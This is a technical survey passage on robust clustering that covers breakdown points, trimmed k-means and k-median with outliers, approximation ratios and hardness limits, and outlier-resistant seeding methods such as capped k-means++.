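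A cluster that keeps only half its samples still has a similarity of 2/3, and Hennig shows that with a lower threshold some clusters could never break down. When two groups of 50 merge, each has a similarity of 2 × 50/(50 + 100) = 2/3 to the merged cluster, so both have broken down. When groups of 70 and 30 merge, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.46, so only the smaller group has broken down. A definition based on centres would not distinguish these two cases.

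A cluster can survive even when every centre goes to infinity. Hennig studies mixture models, which describe the data as a weighted sum of k bell-shaped components and are fitted by choosing the parameters that make the data most likely. If an adversary adds k outliers far from one another, k − 1 of them can take a component each. The last one shares a component with all the real samples and pulls its mean towards infinity. The real samples are still in one cluster, so a group that contained more than half of them has a similarity above 2/3 to that cluster.

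Conversely, a method can recover a group poorly even though no estimated parameter goes to infinity and no component disappears. Hennig takes 45 samples around 0 and five around 5, with σ = 1, and lets the method choose the number of components. The adversary adds two copies each of three of the five samples. Each set of three identical points becomes a cluster, and the other two samples form another. The best match for the original group of five then has a similarity of only 4/7.

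*Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) treats robustness as a property of each cluster as well as of the method. The dissolution point adapts the breakdown point to a single cluster, again by comparing the cluster with its closest match after points have been added. A dataset can contain a large cluster that is hard to dissolve and a small one that a few added points can destroy, so an analyst can report each cluster's robustness separately.

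Isolation robustness concerns whether an adversary who adds g points can merge clusters however well separated they are. For k-means with a fixed k, one distant point is enough. Trimmed k-means resists up to z added points when the data have k groups. Discarding the added points gives an objective value of at most W₀, while a merger gives at least D²/2, so a merger cannot be optimal when the groups are far enough apart.

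### Giving the outliers a component of their own

A mixture model can include an extra component for noise, usually a uniform distribution over the range of the data, instead of discarding a fixed number of points. Hennig proves that this does not raise the breakdown point when k is fixed. For any r below k, adding r outliers can send r components to infinity. A distant outlier widens the range, which lowers the noise density until the noise component can no longer account for the outlier. Replacing the normal components with t-distributions, which have heavier tails, does not help either.

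The distance at which a single outlier causes this failure varies enormously, however. For two groups of 25 around 0 and 5 with σ = 1, Hennig found these thresholds:

| Model with two components | Outlier merges the groups beyond about |
|---|---|
| Normal | 15.2 |
| t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 800 |
| t-distribution with 1 degree of freedom | 3.8 million |
| Normal with uniform noise | 35 million |

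A dataset with a natural range may never contain an outlier that large for the last two models, even though all four have the same poor breakdown point.

Hennig's remedy is to fix the noise density at a constant in advance, so that no outlier can dilute it. This density is improper, meaning that it integrates to infinity over the whole line, but the method can still compare it with the density of the groups at each data point. Coretto and Hennig extend the approach to several dimensions and prove that r added points cannot break the method if two conditions hold. First, the real data must fit k components much better than k − 1, by a margin that grows with r. Second, the real data must contain little enough noise that the method can assign the r added points to the noise component without exceeding that component's upper limit, which they suggest setting at half the data.

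In one dimension, the first condition guarantees that the two groups around 0 and 5 survive one added point. In Hennig's trials they survived two outliers at 50, but with three, a component fitted the outliers and one of the real groups became noise. When the groups lay around 0 and 50, the proof guaranteed that they would survive seven added points, and it took 11 outliers at 500 to break the clustering.

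The general limit for groups of 25 is 25 added points, so the method fails with fewer than half as many. Tighter components give a higher likelihood, and a component that covers 11 copies of the same value can be extremely narrow and high. To withstand 24 planted points, the most any method can, the method would have to take into account a group's size as well as its density.

A method that also estimates the number of components can tolerate even more corruption, since it can give distant outliers their own components. For two very tight and distant groups of 25 points each, Hennig proves that the adversary must add at least 58 points to cause a breakdown, which is more than half the final sample. This is consistent with the limit for addition because his definition doesn't count extra clusters as a failure. He also notes that if the adversary replaces points instead of adding them, the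 breakdown point can never exceed the smallest cluster's share of the data, because the adversary can replace that whole cluster.

### A breakdown point of one half

In *Robust convex clustering*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2019) prove a breakdown point of at least one half under replacement. This seems incompatible with a limit of 5 per cent for ten groups.

Convex clustering gives every sample xᵢ its own centre uᵢ and charges for differences between the centres. The robust version minimises

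Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ − uᵢ) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|,

where ℓ is Huber's penalty, applied to each coordinate and linear beyond a threshold τ. Samples whose centres coincide form a cluster, and a larger λ produces fewer clusters. Without the second sum, every centre would sit on its own sample, and moving one sample to infinity would take its centre along. Liu and colleagues prove that the second sum raises the breakdown point from 1/n to at least one half in p dimensions if

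τ/λ < ⌊n/2⌋/√p.

Breakdown here again means that the centres move arbitrarily far, so the theorem guarantees only that they stay bounded and does not cover which samples are assigned to the same centre. Hennig had already warned that a method that returns the same constants for every dataset never breaks down in this sense.

The condition on τ/λ forces all the centres to coincide. To see this, put every uᵢ at a common point c and let ψᵢ be the pull of sample i on its centre, which has size at most τ√p. Choose c so that these pulls sum to zero. Now let each centre j pull back on centre i with a force (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)/n. Over all j, these forces sum to ψᵢ, so every centre is in balance. Each force is at most 2τ√p/n, which is less than λ under the theorem's condition, and the second sum can supply any force up to λ between coinciding centres. Because the problem is convex, this arrangement is optimal,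 and because the forces are strictly below λ, it is the only optimum.

Under that condition, the method puts all the samples in one cluster, whether or not the data are corrupted. For example, with 50 samples at 0, 50 at 10 and τ = 3, the condition is λ > 0.06, and for any such λ the two real groups merge even with no outliers. The breakdown point of one half is the usual value for a single robust centre.

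Liu and colleagues also report simulations in which their method recovered two groups perfectly. They generated 50 samples in 20 or 50 dimensions and corrupted a fifth of the coordinates in 10 per cent of the samples. Convex clustering with squared distances and the usual weights did no better than chance on the same data. The proved breakdown point of one half does not apply to these simulations, because they chose λ to produce two clusters and gave distant pairs of samples less weight in the second sum, whereas the theorem sets all weights to one.

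## How low a cost can be guaranteed when some points may be discarded?

The trimmed k-means clustering with the lowest possible cost tolerates z replaced points when the real groups are large and far enough apart, but finding the best clustering is hard even on clean data. Karthik and Minzer (2026) note in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* that k-means is NP-hard in the plane if k may be large, and for k = 2 if the dimension may be large. Fast algorithms can therefore only approximate the best clustering, and the known approximation ratios ρ for trimmed costs are several times worse than those for clean data.

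The goal is to choose k centres with the lowest trimmed cost. The discarded samples are always the z farthest from the centres, so an algorithm only has to search for the centres.

Statisticians and computer scientists arrived at this objective separately. In 1997 Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced trimmed k-means, which fixes the share of samples to discard and minimises the average squared distance of the rest. In 2001 Charikar, Khuller, Mount and Narasimhan introduced clustering with outliers, which minimises the total instead. The total is the average multiplied by the constant n − z, so the same centres minimise both.

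Statisticians let the centres lie anywhere in space and study what happens as the sample grows. Computer scientists usually allow any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, often choose the centres from a list of candidates, and look for an approximation ratio that holds on every dataset.

### What a low trimmed cost guarantees

Let W be the lowest clustering cost of the n real samples before an adversary replaces z of them.

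1. The centres that achieve W still exist after the attack. With these centres and the planted points discarded, the n − z inliers cost at most W, so the lowest trimmed cost is at most W.
2. An algorithm with ratio ρ finds centres whose trimmed cost is at most ρW.
3. After trimming, n − z points remain, and at most z of them are planted. At least n − 2z real samples therefore have a total cost of at most ρW.

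The argument needs no assumption about the real groups or the planted points. It also works when the adversary adds points instead of replacing them, with W as the lowest cost of the n − z real samples. If centres must be samples, an adversary that replaces points can remove the best centres, and the bound in step 1 rises to 2W for k-median and 4W for k-means.

Suppose n = 1,000 and z = 50. The best known ratio for k-median with outliers is 6.994, so at least 900 real samples have an average distance to their centres of at most 7.8 times the clean average. For k-means the best known ratio is 53.002, but it applies to squared distances, so the root-mean-square distance of the 900 samples is at most 7.7 times the clean value.

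The loss of 2z samples can occur. Suppose 960 real samples lie around 0 and 40 lie around 1,000, with k = 2 and z = 40. The adversary replaces 40 samples of the large group with a group at −1,000 that is slightly tighter than the one at 1,000. The trimmed cost is then lowest when the planted group gets a centre and the small real group is discarded, which leaves 920 real samples. New data from the same source would still fall near 1,000 in 4 per cent of cases, so the excess distortion is about 0.04 × 1,000² = 40,000, even though the trimmed cost on the sample is minimal.

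Trimming can discard a small group even without an adversary. This can happen with the same 1,000 real samples before the attack if the large group follows a normal distribution on the line with noise level σ. If one centre goes to the small group and the other to the large group, the cost after discarding the large group's 40 farthest samples is about 724σ². Discarding the small group and splitting the large one between the two centres lowers the cost to about 349σ². No solution can discard all of a group with more than 2z samples.

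An approximation ratio ρ above 1 also weakens the guarantee that groups aren't merged. The optimal trimmed k-means clustering never assigns samples from two groups to the same centre if the squared gap between the groups exceeds 2W. An approximate solution may have a cost as high as ρW, so the same guarantee requires the squared gap to exceed 2ρW. For ρ = 53.002, the gap must be about 7.3 times as wide.

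### Discarding more than z points

Charikar and colleagues obtained the first approximation ratio for k-median with outliers by relaxing the limit on discards. For any γ > 0, their algorithm discards up to (1 + γ)z points and achieves a cost of at most 4(1 + 1/γ) times the lowest trimmed cost with z discards (reported in Jiang and Zhou, 2026, *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering*).

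Putting a price on discards leads to exactly this trade-off. Let OPT be the lowest trimmed cost with z discards, and charge λ for every discarded sample instead of limiting their number. Suppose an algorithm finds a solution with

(cost of the kept samples) + 4λ × (number discarded) ≤ 4(OPT + λz).

The right side is four times the penalized cost of the optimal trimmed solution. With λ = OPT/(γz), ignoring the cost of the kept points shows that the algorithm discards at most (1 + γ)z points. Ignoring the penalties for discarded points instead shows that the kept points cost at most 4(1 + 1/γ) OPT. The value of OPT is unknown, but the algorithm can try a range of guesses.

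The factor 4 in front of the discards on the left matters because, with an ordinary ratio of 4 for the total, the left side would contain only λ times the number discarded, and the algorithm could discard four times as many points. The same difficulty arises in Dabas (2026), *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Capacitated Facility Location with Outliers*, where each centre can serve only a limited number of points. An inequality with equal weights on the discards of both solutions again makes the penalties cancel, and the resulting ratio is about 5.455.

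With γ = 1, the bound for k-median is 8 and the algorithm may discard 2z points. With γ = 0.1, it may discard only 1.1z points, but the bound rises to 44. The cost guarantee covers n − (2 + γ)z of the real samples.

In 2008, Chen gave the first constant-factor approximation algorithm for k-median with exactly k centres and at most z discarded points. Dabas, Khuller and Rivkin (2025), in *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers*, say that the method combines a penalty for each centre with local search, and that the constant is large and unspecified.

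### Why local search and linear programming fail

Local search starts with any k centres and swaps a few of them for others as long as this lowers the cost. On clean k-median it achieves a ratio of 3 + η. With outliers it can get stuck arbitrarily far from the optimum, whatever fixed number of centres it may swap at once. Dabas attributes this finding to Friggstad and colleagues.

A small example shows how. Let k = 4 and z = 6, and suppose the data consist of

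- two large groups of 100 identical samples each, a distance 1 apart;
- three pairs of identical samples;
- two triples, each with a middle sample and two others at distance 1 from it.

All other distances are at least 1,000. Suppose the search has reached a solution with a centre on each pair and on one large group. This solution discards both triples and has a k-median cost of 100. The best solution has a centre on each triple and each large group, discards the pairs, and has a cost of 4.

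To reach the solution of cost 4, the search would have to move three centres at once. Moving one centre from a pair to a triple saves one discard, which lowers the cost by 1, but serving the triple adds 2. Moving a centre from a pair to the second large group leaves eight samples without a nearby centre, two more than the search may discard. No combination of two moves helps either. Larger groups and longer distances can make the ratio between the two costs, 100 and 4, as large as we like. With q groups of q − 1 samples and q − 1 groups of q samples, a search that swaps fewer than q centres at once gets stuck in the same way.

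A fifth centre would remove the trap because it could be placed in the second large group. More generally, Friggstad and colleagues prove that local search achieves a ratio of at most 3 + η when it uses (1 + η)k centres and respects the limit on discards.

The other standard approach is to solve a linear program that allows fractions of centres and then round the fractions. For each candidate centre i and sample j, let yᵢ be the fraction of i that is open, xᵢⱼ the share of j that i serves, and oⱼ the share of j that the solution discards. With dᵢⱼ as the distance between i and j, the natural program is to minimise

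Σ dᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ + oⱼ ≥ 1 for every sample j,
- xᵢⱼ ≤ yᵢ for every i and j,
- Σ yᵢ ≤ k and Σ oⱼ ≤ z,

with every variable between 0 and 1. If all the variables had to be 0 or 1, this would be k-median with outliers exactly.

In one example, 50 samples lie at 0, 50 at 10 and ten at a very distant point M, with k = 2 centres and z = 9 discards allowed. With whole centres, one must go to M, because only nine of the ten samples there can be discarded. The other can go to 0. Discarding nine of the samples at 10 then leaves 41 at distance 10 from their centre, for a cost of 41 × 10 = 410.

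The cost is much lower if centres and discards can be fractional. The fractional solution opens the centre at 0 fully, the one at 10 to nine tenths and the one at M to one tenth. Each distant sample is one tenth served and nine tenths discarded, which uses up all nine discards. The samples at 10 get a tenth of their service from 0, at a cost of 1 each, so the total cost is 50. With whole centres, the cost is 8.2 times as high, and the ratio approaches z + 1 as the groups at 0 and 10 grow. Therefore, no method that compares its result with this program can prove a constant ratio.

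For facility location, in which each open centre has an opening cost and k isn't fixed, Charikar and colleagues repaired the corresponding program by guessing the most expensive centre in the optimal solution. This gave an approximation ratio of 3, which later work improved to 2. K-median has no opening costs, and Dabas and colleagues call it harder and less well understood.

### Rounding in stages

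Krishnaswamy, Li and Sandeep overcame this problem for k-median and k-means. Their algorithm first guesses the few centres that account for a large part of the optimal cost and fixes them in the solution, which handles examples like the one above. It then rounds every distance up to the next value in the sequence a, aτ, aτ², …, where τ > 1 and a is chosen at random. This multiplies each distance by (τ − 1)/ln τ on average.

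The algorithm then works in stages:

1. It gives each sample a ball that contains the candidate centres serving it in the fractional solution.
2. It finds a corner solution of the linear program, in which as many constraints as possible hold with equality.
3. If the ball of a partly discarded sample contains fractions that add up to one centre, the algorithm commits to serving that sample. If the fractions in the closer part of a committed sample's ball, one distance level down, add up to one, it shrinks the ball to that part.
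4. It selects balls that do not overlap, with a preference for small ones, and requires each to contain exactly one centre. Then it returns to step 2.

When the procedure stops making changes, every constraint that still matters applies to a separate ball, except for the limits on the number of centres and discards. These two limits can leave at most two candidate centres partly open, and because of the guesses made at the start, rounding those two adds little to the clustering cost.

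A committed sample's ball may have given way to a smaller overlapping one, and that ball to a smaller one still. If the sample's own ball has radius r, following this chain leads to an open centre at a distance of at most

3r + 2r/τ + 2r/τ² + … = r(3τ − 1)/(τ − 1).

For k-median, multiplying the factor (3τ − 1)/(τ − 1) by the average effect of rounding gives a ratio of (3τ − 1)/ln τ. Its lowest value is 7.081, at τ ≈ 2.36. For k-means, the factor is squared, and rounding up multiplies a squared distance by (τ² − 1)/(2 ln τ) on average. The product of these two terms has a minimum of 53.002, at τ ≈ 2.25. Both ratios include an extra η for the early guesses.

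Gupta, Moseley and Zhou later refined the rounding and reached a ratio of 6.994 + η for k-median. Dabas's November 2026 literature review still listed this as the best ratio, and Jiang and Zhou give 53.002 + η as the best for k-means. The algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed η, but the exponent of n grows as η shrinks, so they are of little use on large datasets.

### When every cluster is large

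A much simpler method can match these ratios if every cluster in the optimal trimmed solution has at least 3z points. Jiang and Zhou compute the distance from each point to its 2z-th nearest neighbour, discard the z points with the largest distances, and run any k-means algorithm for clean data on the rest. They prove that the lowest k-means cost of the remaining points is at most nine times the lowest trimmed cost.

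The proof compares the method's discards with those of the optimal solution. Let T be the smallest 2z-th-neighbour distance among the samples the method discards. Suppose the method discards a sample y that the optimal solution keeps. At most 2z points lie closer than T to y, so at least z members of y's cluster are at least T from y. By the triangle inequality, either y or each of those z members is at least T/2 from the cluster's centre. The optimal cost therefore includes at least T²/4 for every such sample.

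Each time the method wrongly discards a sample, it keeps one that the optimal solution discards. In the worst case, the kept sample is 3T/2 from the nearest centre and the discarded one is T/2 from it. This swap adds 9T²/4 − T²/4 = 2T² to the cost, which is eight times the discarded sample's contribution of T²/4 to the optimal cost, so the total is at most nine times the optimum. If the kept sample were farther away, at least z of its neighbours would also be far from every centre, and the optimal cost would be higher too.

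Adding up the distances to several neighbours lowers the factor from 9 to 5.98. The final ratio is this factor multiplied by the clean algorithm's ratio. *An Improved Greedy Approximation for (Metric) k-Means* achieves 5.83 in general metric spaces, which gives a final ratio of about 34.9, compared with 53.002 without the assumption on cluster sizes. The method uses exactly k centres and z discards.

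An adversary may be able to break the assumption by planting z points in a tight group. If the optimal solution gives that group a centre, the resulting cluster has only z points. This cannot happen for k-means if the real groups are well separated and have at least 5z samples each, because each real group then keeps a centre and at least 3z samples. With ten groups of 100, this condition allows z = 20, whereas the optimal trimmed clustering withstands 49 replacements if the groups are far enough apart.

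### Algorithms that are exponential only in k or z

Better ratios are possible when k or z is small. If the centres come from a list of m candidates, one can compute the trimmed cost of every set of k candidates and choose the lowest. This finds the exact optimum, and for m = 1,000 and k = 3 it means checking about 166 million sets. If z is small, one can try every set of z discards and run an algorithm for clean data on the remaining points. One of these sets is the optimal one, so the ratio is the same as for clean data, but with n = 1,000 and z = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try.

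Parameterised algorithms run in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where f may grow exponentially or faster, so neither k nor z appears in the exponent of n. Buhai and colleagues outline how such an algorithm achieves a ratio of 1 + 2/e + η, about 1.736, for clean k-median. For each optimal cluster, the algorithm guesses the sample closest to the centre and the distance r between them, then adds an imaginary centre at distance r from that sample.

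If another sample of the cluster lies t from the true centre, then t ≥ r, and its distance to the imaginary centre is at most t + r + r ≤ 3t. The imaginary centres therefore cost at most three times the optimum. The algorithm next selects real centres near the guessed samples so as to reduce the cost, and a standard method for such selection problems achieves at least a share 1 − 1/e of the largest possible saving. The result costs at most

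(1 − 1/e) OPT + (1/e) × 3 OPT = (1 + 2/e) OPT,

where OPT is now the clean optimum. To limit the number of guesses, the algorithm first condenses the data into a small weighted set of points, known as a coreset.

The algorithm can also guess which points to discard. If every outlier gets its own centre, the best clustering with k + z centres costs no more than the best trimmed clustering with k. An ordinary clustering with k + z centres therefore represents the whole dataset well, and the algorithm can condense the data around those centres. It then tries every way of choosing outliers from the condensed set and solves a clean problem each time. The ratio stays close to the clean one, but the running time is exponential in z as well. Dabas cites a ratio of 3 + η in time parameterised by k, z and η for the harder version in which each centre has limited capacity.

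The approximation ratio depends on where the centres may be placed. For k-median without outliers, Anand and Lee (2024), in *Separating k-Median from the Supplier Version*, achieve a ratio of 1.546 in time f(k) times a power of n when every sample may be a centre. In Euclidean space, Karthik and Minzer describe algorithms for k-means without outliers that achieve a ratio of 1 + η, with running time exponential only in k/η, up to logarithmic factors. Jiang and Zhou consider the parameterised algorithms that handle outliers impractical even for moderate k and z.

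### How clean k-median reached its limit

The first constant approximation ratio for clean k-median was 6⅔. By the early 2020s it had fallen to 2.613, and *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to 2 + η.

Much of this progress came from replacing the limit of k centres with a penalty for each centre used. Raising the penalty reduces the number of centres, so an algorithm can search for two solutions, one with fewer than k centres and one with more, and combine them. For a long time, combining them added substantially to the clustering cost. The main advance was to find a good solution with slightly more than k centres and then treat two cases separately. If the optimal cost hardly changes when k is reduced a little, the algorithm can aim for slightly fewer than k centres, so that the extra ones bring the total to k. If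 the optimal cost rises noticeably, the data have enough structure for other methods to work.

*A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) then changed how the algorithm opens centres. In the classical version, each sample has a growing budget α and offers α − d towards opening a candidate centre at distance d. The candidate opens once the offers cover its price. The new rule lowers the offer to α − 1.224d, so distant candidates get less support. Together with a ratio of 1.89 for the structured data, this gives a ratio of 1.95. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found a more complicated rule that improves the ratio of the pricing step from 1.9499 to 1.844, and proved that rules of this type cannot bring it below 1.8 with the same analysis.

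In the same month, *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached a factor of 1.9999 with a different method. The method repeatedly opens a random candidate centre from a fractional solution and closes the candidates that relied on it. It can lose a factor of 2 only for samples whose possible centres are all about equally far away, and a second rounding method does better on those.

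An OpenAI preprint dated September 2026 gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for clean k-median with an approximation ratio of 1 + 2/e + η, where η can be arbitrarily small. No polynomial-time algorithm can go below 1 + 2/e unless P = NP, so only η is left to improve. The proof builds on earlier work by members of Byrka's group and changes which candidates close when another opens. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "The metric k-median approximation threshold and recovery". A companion preprint proves a weaker ratio, slightly below 2, by extending the method of Cohen-Addad and colleagues.

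The OpenAI algorithm is for data in which no samples are discarded. It also gives 1 + 2/e + η with outliers if z is a fixed number, because one can run it on every set of n − z samples. For a fixed corrupted fraction ε, however, z grows with n and the number of sets grows exponentially. The best ratios in general metric spaces for unrestricted k and z are as follows.

| Problem | Best ratio in polynomial time | Impossible to beat unless P = NP |
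|---|---|---|
| k-median, clean | 1.736 + η | 1.736 |
| k-median with outliers | 6.994 + η | 1.736 |
| k-means, clean | 5.83 | 3.943 |
| k-means with outliers | 53.002 + η | 3.943 |

The known limits on the ratio with outliers are the same as those for clean data, which is the special case z = 0. Nobody has proved that outliers make a good ratio harder to achieve, and a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio near 1.736 may exist for them too.

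### Limits that need only P ≠ NP

The values 1.736 and 3.943 come from a problem about covering elements with sets. Given a collection of sets, it is NP-hard to tell whether some k of them cover every element or no k of them cover more than a share of about 1 − 1/e. In the clustering version of this problem, each element becomes a sample and each set becomes a candidate centre. A sample is at distance 1 from the sets that contain it and at distance 3 from the others.

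If k sets cover everything, the average distance is 1. Otherwise at least about 1/e of the samples are at distance 3, so the average is at least (1 − 1/e) + 3/e = 1 + 2/e. Squaring the distances gives (1 − 1/e) + 9/e = 1 + 8/e, or 3.943, for k-means. An algorithm with a lower ratio could distinguish the two cases. When any sample may be a centre, the limit for k-median falls to 1 + 1/e, about 1.37, as Anand and Lee note.

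Euclidean space rules out some of these distance patterns, so better ratios are possible there. Byrka and colleagues reach 1.71955 for clean Euclidean k-median and 3.667 + η for clean Euclidean k-means, both below the limits for general metric spaces. They report that achieving a ratio below 1.07 for Euclidean k-median is NP-hard when the centres must come from a list, as is achieving a ratio below 1.015 when they may lie anywhere.

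### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other limits relied on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three terms can be true. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH, and with it a stronger version called SETH, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√log n, which grows slightly more slowly than n.

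The refutation does not disprove P ≠ NP, so every limit in the table still holds. But it also refutes Gap-ETH, which is the same claim about an easier problem, distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT solves that problem too.

The claim that parameterised algorithms cannot beat 1 + 2/e for clean k-median relied on Gap-ETH. Buhai and colleagues mention a related limit, that under Gap-ETH no algorithm running in time f(β, η) times a power of n could beat 1 + 2/e on all data where removing one centre raises the optimal cost by at least a factor 1 + β. Both statements could still be true, but they now need a different proof. The same holds for a lower bound on the time needed to get within 1 + η of the best k-means cost in a fixed number of dimensions.

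Some running-time limits proved from ETH also hold under weaker assumptions. Dabas and colleagues study a version of k-median in which the user sets a separate limit on discards for each of ω demographic groups. They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in ω, and use ETH to conclude that no algorithm solves it in time f(ω) times a fixed power of n. The hardness proof doesn't depend on ETH, so the conclusion also follows from FPT ≠ W[1]. Under that assumption, for example, no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a network in time f(k) times a fixed power of the network's size. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives other running-time limits, previously based on ETH, from the same assumption.

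The Almost ETH assumption states that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c < 1. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to refute it. Under this assumption, Karthik and Minzer prove that getting within a factor of 1 + η of the best Euclidean k-means cost takes more than 2^((k/η)^0.99) times any fixed power of the input size, for suitable ranges of k and η. If the assumption holds, the known algorithms are therefore close to the best possible. Karthik and Minzer also prove a similar bound for k-median. An earlier proof of the k-means bound assumed that certain graph problems need exponential time, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol disproved this for the range the proof required.

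None of this makes clustering faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

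## Which robust methods run on millions of points?

The algorithms with the best proven approximation ratios for trimmed cost are far too slow for a million samples, so analysts use variants of Lloyd's algorithm instead. The simplest robust variant is k-means--, which Chawla and Gionis proposed in 2013. In each round it assigns every sample to its nearest centre, sets aside the z samples farthest from their centres, and moves each centre to the average of its remaining samples. No step can raise the trimmed cost, so the algorithm always stops.

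The solution k-means-- reaches depends on its starting centres. Suppose 50 samples lie at 0, 50 at 10 and one planted point at 1,000, with k = 2 and z = 1. From starting centres at 0 and 10, k-means-- sets the planted point aside and reaches a trimmed cost of zero. From 0 and 1,000, the samples farthest from their nearest centre are the real ones at 10, so the algorithm sets one of those aside, moves the first centre to 4.95 and stops with a trimmed cost of about 2,475. Grunau and Rozhoň (2020) note the same dependence in *Adapting k-means algorithms for outliers*. Much of the work on fast robust clustering is about choosing the starting centres, which is called seeding.

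### How k-means++ picks outliers

The most popular seeding method is k-means++. It picks the first centre uniformly at random from the samples. For each further centre, a sample's probability of being chosen is proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. On average, the resulting k-means cost before Lloyd's algorithm starts is at most 5(ln k + 2) times the lowest possible, or about 21.5 times for k = 10.

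Sampling centres with probability proportional to squared distance makes outliers more likely to be chosen. In the two-group example with one planted point at M, if the first centre is at 0, the 50 samples at 10 have a total weight of 50 × 10² = 5,000 and the planted point has a weight of M². The planted point therefore becomes the second centre with probability M²/(M² + 5,000), which is 7 per cent for M = 20, 67 per cent for M = 100 and 99.5 per cent for M = 1,000. With uniform sampling, the probability would be about 1 per cent.

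The widely used library scikit-learn uses a greedy variant by default, which draws several candidates for each centre and keeps the one that lowers the k-means cost most. This makes the problem worse when the outlier is distant. With M = 100, placing the second centre on the planted point leaves a cost of 5,000, while placing it at 10 leaves 8,100. The greedy variant therefore keeps the planted point whenever it is among the candidates. Drawing two candidates instead of one raises the probability of choosing the planted point from 67 to 89 per cent.

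The guarantee for k-means++ still holds on corrupted data, but it doesn't bound the cost of the inliers alone. It compares the result with the lowest k-means cost of all the samples, including outliers, and for M = 100 the lowest-cost clustering merges the two real groups. Bhaskara, Vadgama and Xu (2019), in *Greedy Sampling for Approximate Clustering in the Presence of Outliers*, point out that if 10k points have very large coordinates, k-means++ chooses only outliers as centers.

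The similarly named "noisy k-means++" problem assumes that the data are clean but the sampling probabilities are slightly wrong, for instance because of rounding errors, so the guarantees below don't cover planted points. *Noisy, Greedy and Not So Greedy k-means++* (Bhattacharya, Eube and colleagues, 2019) lets an adversary multiply each probability by a factor close to 1 and proves an approximation ratio of order log² k. *Noisy k-means++ is Not too Noisy* (Shah, 2026) proves that if these factors lie between 1 − θ and 1 + θ, the expected cost is at most 8(ln k + 2)((1 + θ)/(1 − θ))⁴ times the lowest possible.

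### Capping the probabilities

T-kmeans++, by Bhaskara and colleagues, limits how much weight any single point can have. Let OPT be the lowest trimmed cost after discarding z points. The method samples each new centre with probability proportional to the smaller of the squared distance and a cap b · OPT/z, where b is a constant the user picks. The z outliers therefore have a total weight of at most b · OPT, however far away they lie.

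Suppose these capped squared distances, for the chosen centres, sum to at most a · OPT over all samples. The method discards every sample whose squared distance exceeds the cap. Each discarded sample contributes b · OPT/z to the sum, so the method discards at most az/b samples. The squared distances of the remaining samples sum to at most a · OPT.

With exactly k centres, a is of order log k, so the method may discard on the order of z log k points. With (1 + c)k centres, a single run achieves

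a = (b + 64)(1 + c)/((1 − p)c)

with probability at least p. For 2k centres, b = 64 and p = 0.1, the cost is at most 284 OPT and the method discards at most 4.4z points. Thirty runs would bring the chance of at least one success to 96 per cent. Guessing OPT adds a logarithmic factor to the running time.

The same idea works for k-centre, where the usual greedy method always picks the sample farthest from the existing centres. Bhaskara and colleagues instead pick at random among the samples farther than 2r from the existing centres, where r is a guess at the best radius. With probability at least 3/4, all but at most (4 ln k + 1)z samples are then within 2r of a centre. For k = 10, the method may discard up to 10.2z samples.

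Grunau and Rozhoň reduce the discards to (1 + γ)z by setting the cap higher, at about OPT/(γz). The outliers can then have a total weight of OPT/γ, and many draws hit them. But as long as the capped cost of the samples that the optimal solution keeps exceeds 20 OPT, each draw has

- a chance of at least γ/2 of hitting one of those samples,
- then a chance of at least 1/2 that the sample belongs to a cluster whose capped cost is still ten or more times its optimum,
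- then a chance of at least 1/5 that the new centre brings this cluster's cost below that level.

This repairs a cluster about every 20/γ draws on average, so a number of draws proportional to k/γ is enough. The higher cap also means that the method discards few real samples by mistake, because once the capped cost of these samples is at most 20 OPT, only about 20γz of them can reach the cap.

That still leaves k/γ centres instead of k. To get k, Grunau and Rozhoň start with k centres and repeat a swap. They draw one more centre from the capped distribution, then delete the one of the k + 1 centres whose removal raises the capped cost least. The final clustering has k centres, at most (1 + γ)z discarded points and a cost of order OPT/γ. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes k/γ swaps and time proportional to nk/γ.

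Grunau and Rozhoň prove that a method that discards exactly z points must compute on the order of z² distances to achieve a constant approximation ratio. If the method may discard a constant multiple of z, about nk²/z distances are enough when z is much larger than k and much smaller than n. For a million points with k = 10 and z = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first case requires 100 million distances, while 10,000 are enough in the second. The algorithm for the second case gets faster as z grows, because it can ignore more of the data when more mistakes are allowed.

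### Mixing in uniform draws

*Robust k-means++* (Deshpande, Kacham and Pratap, 2020) avoids guessing OPT. It samples a number of candidate centers proportional to k/δ. Each draw picks points in proportion to their squared distance from the nearest center chosen so far with probability one half, and uniformly otherwise. With constant probability, some k of these candidates have a cost of at most 5 OPT after discarding z + δn points.

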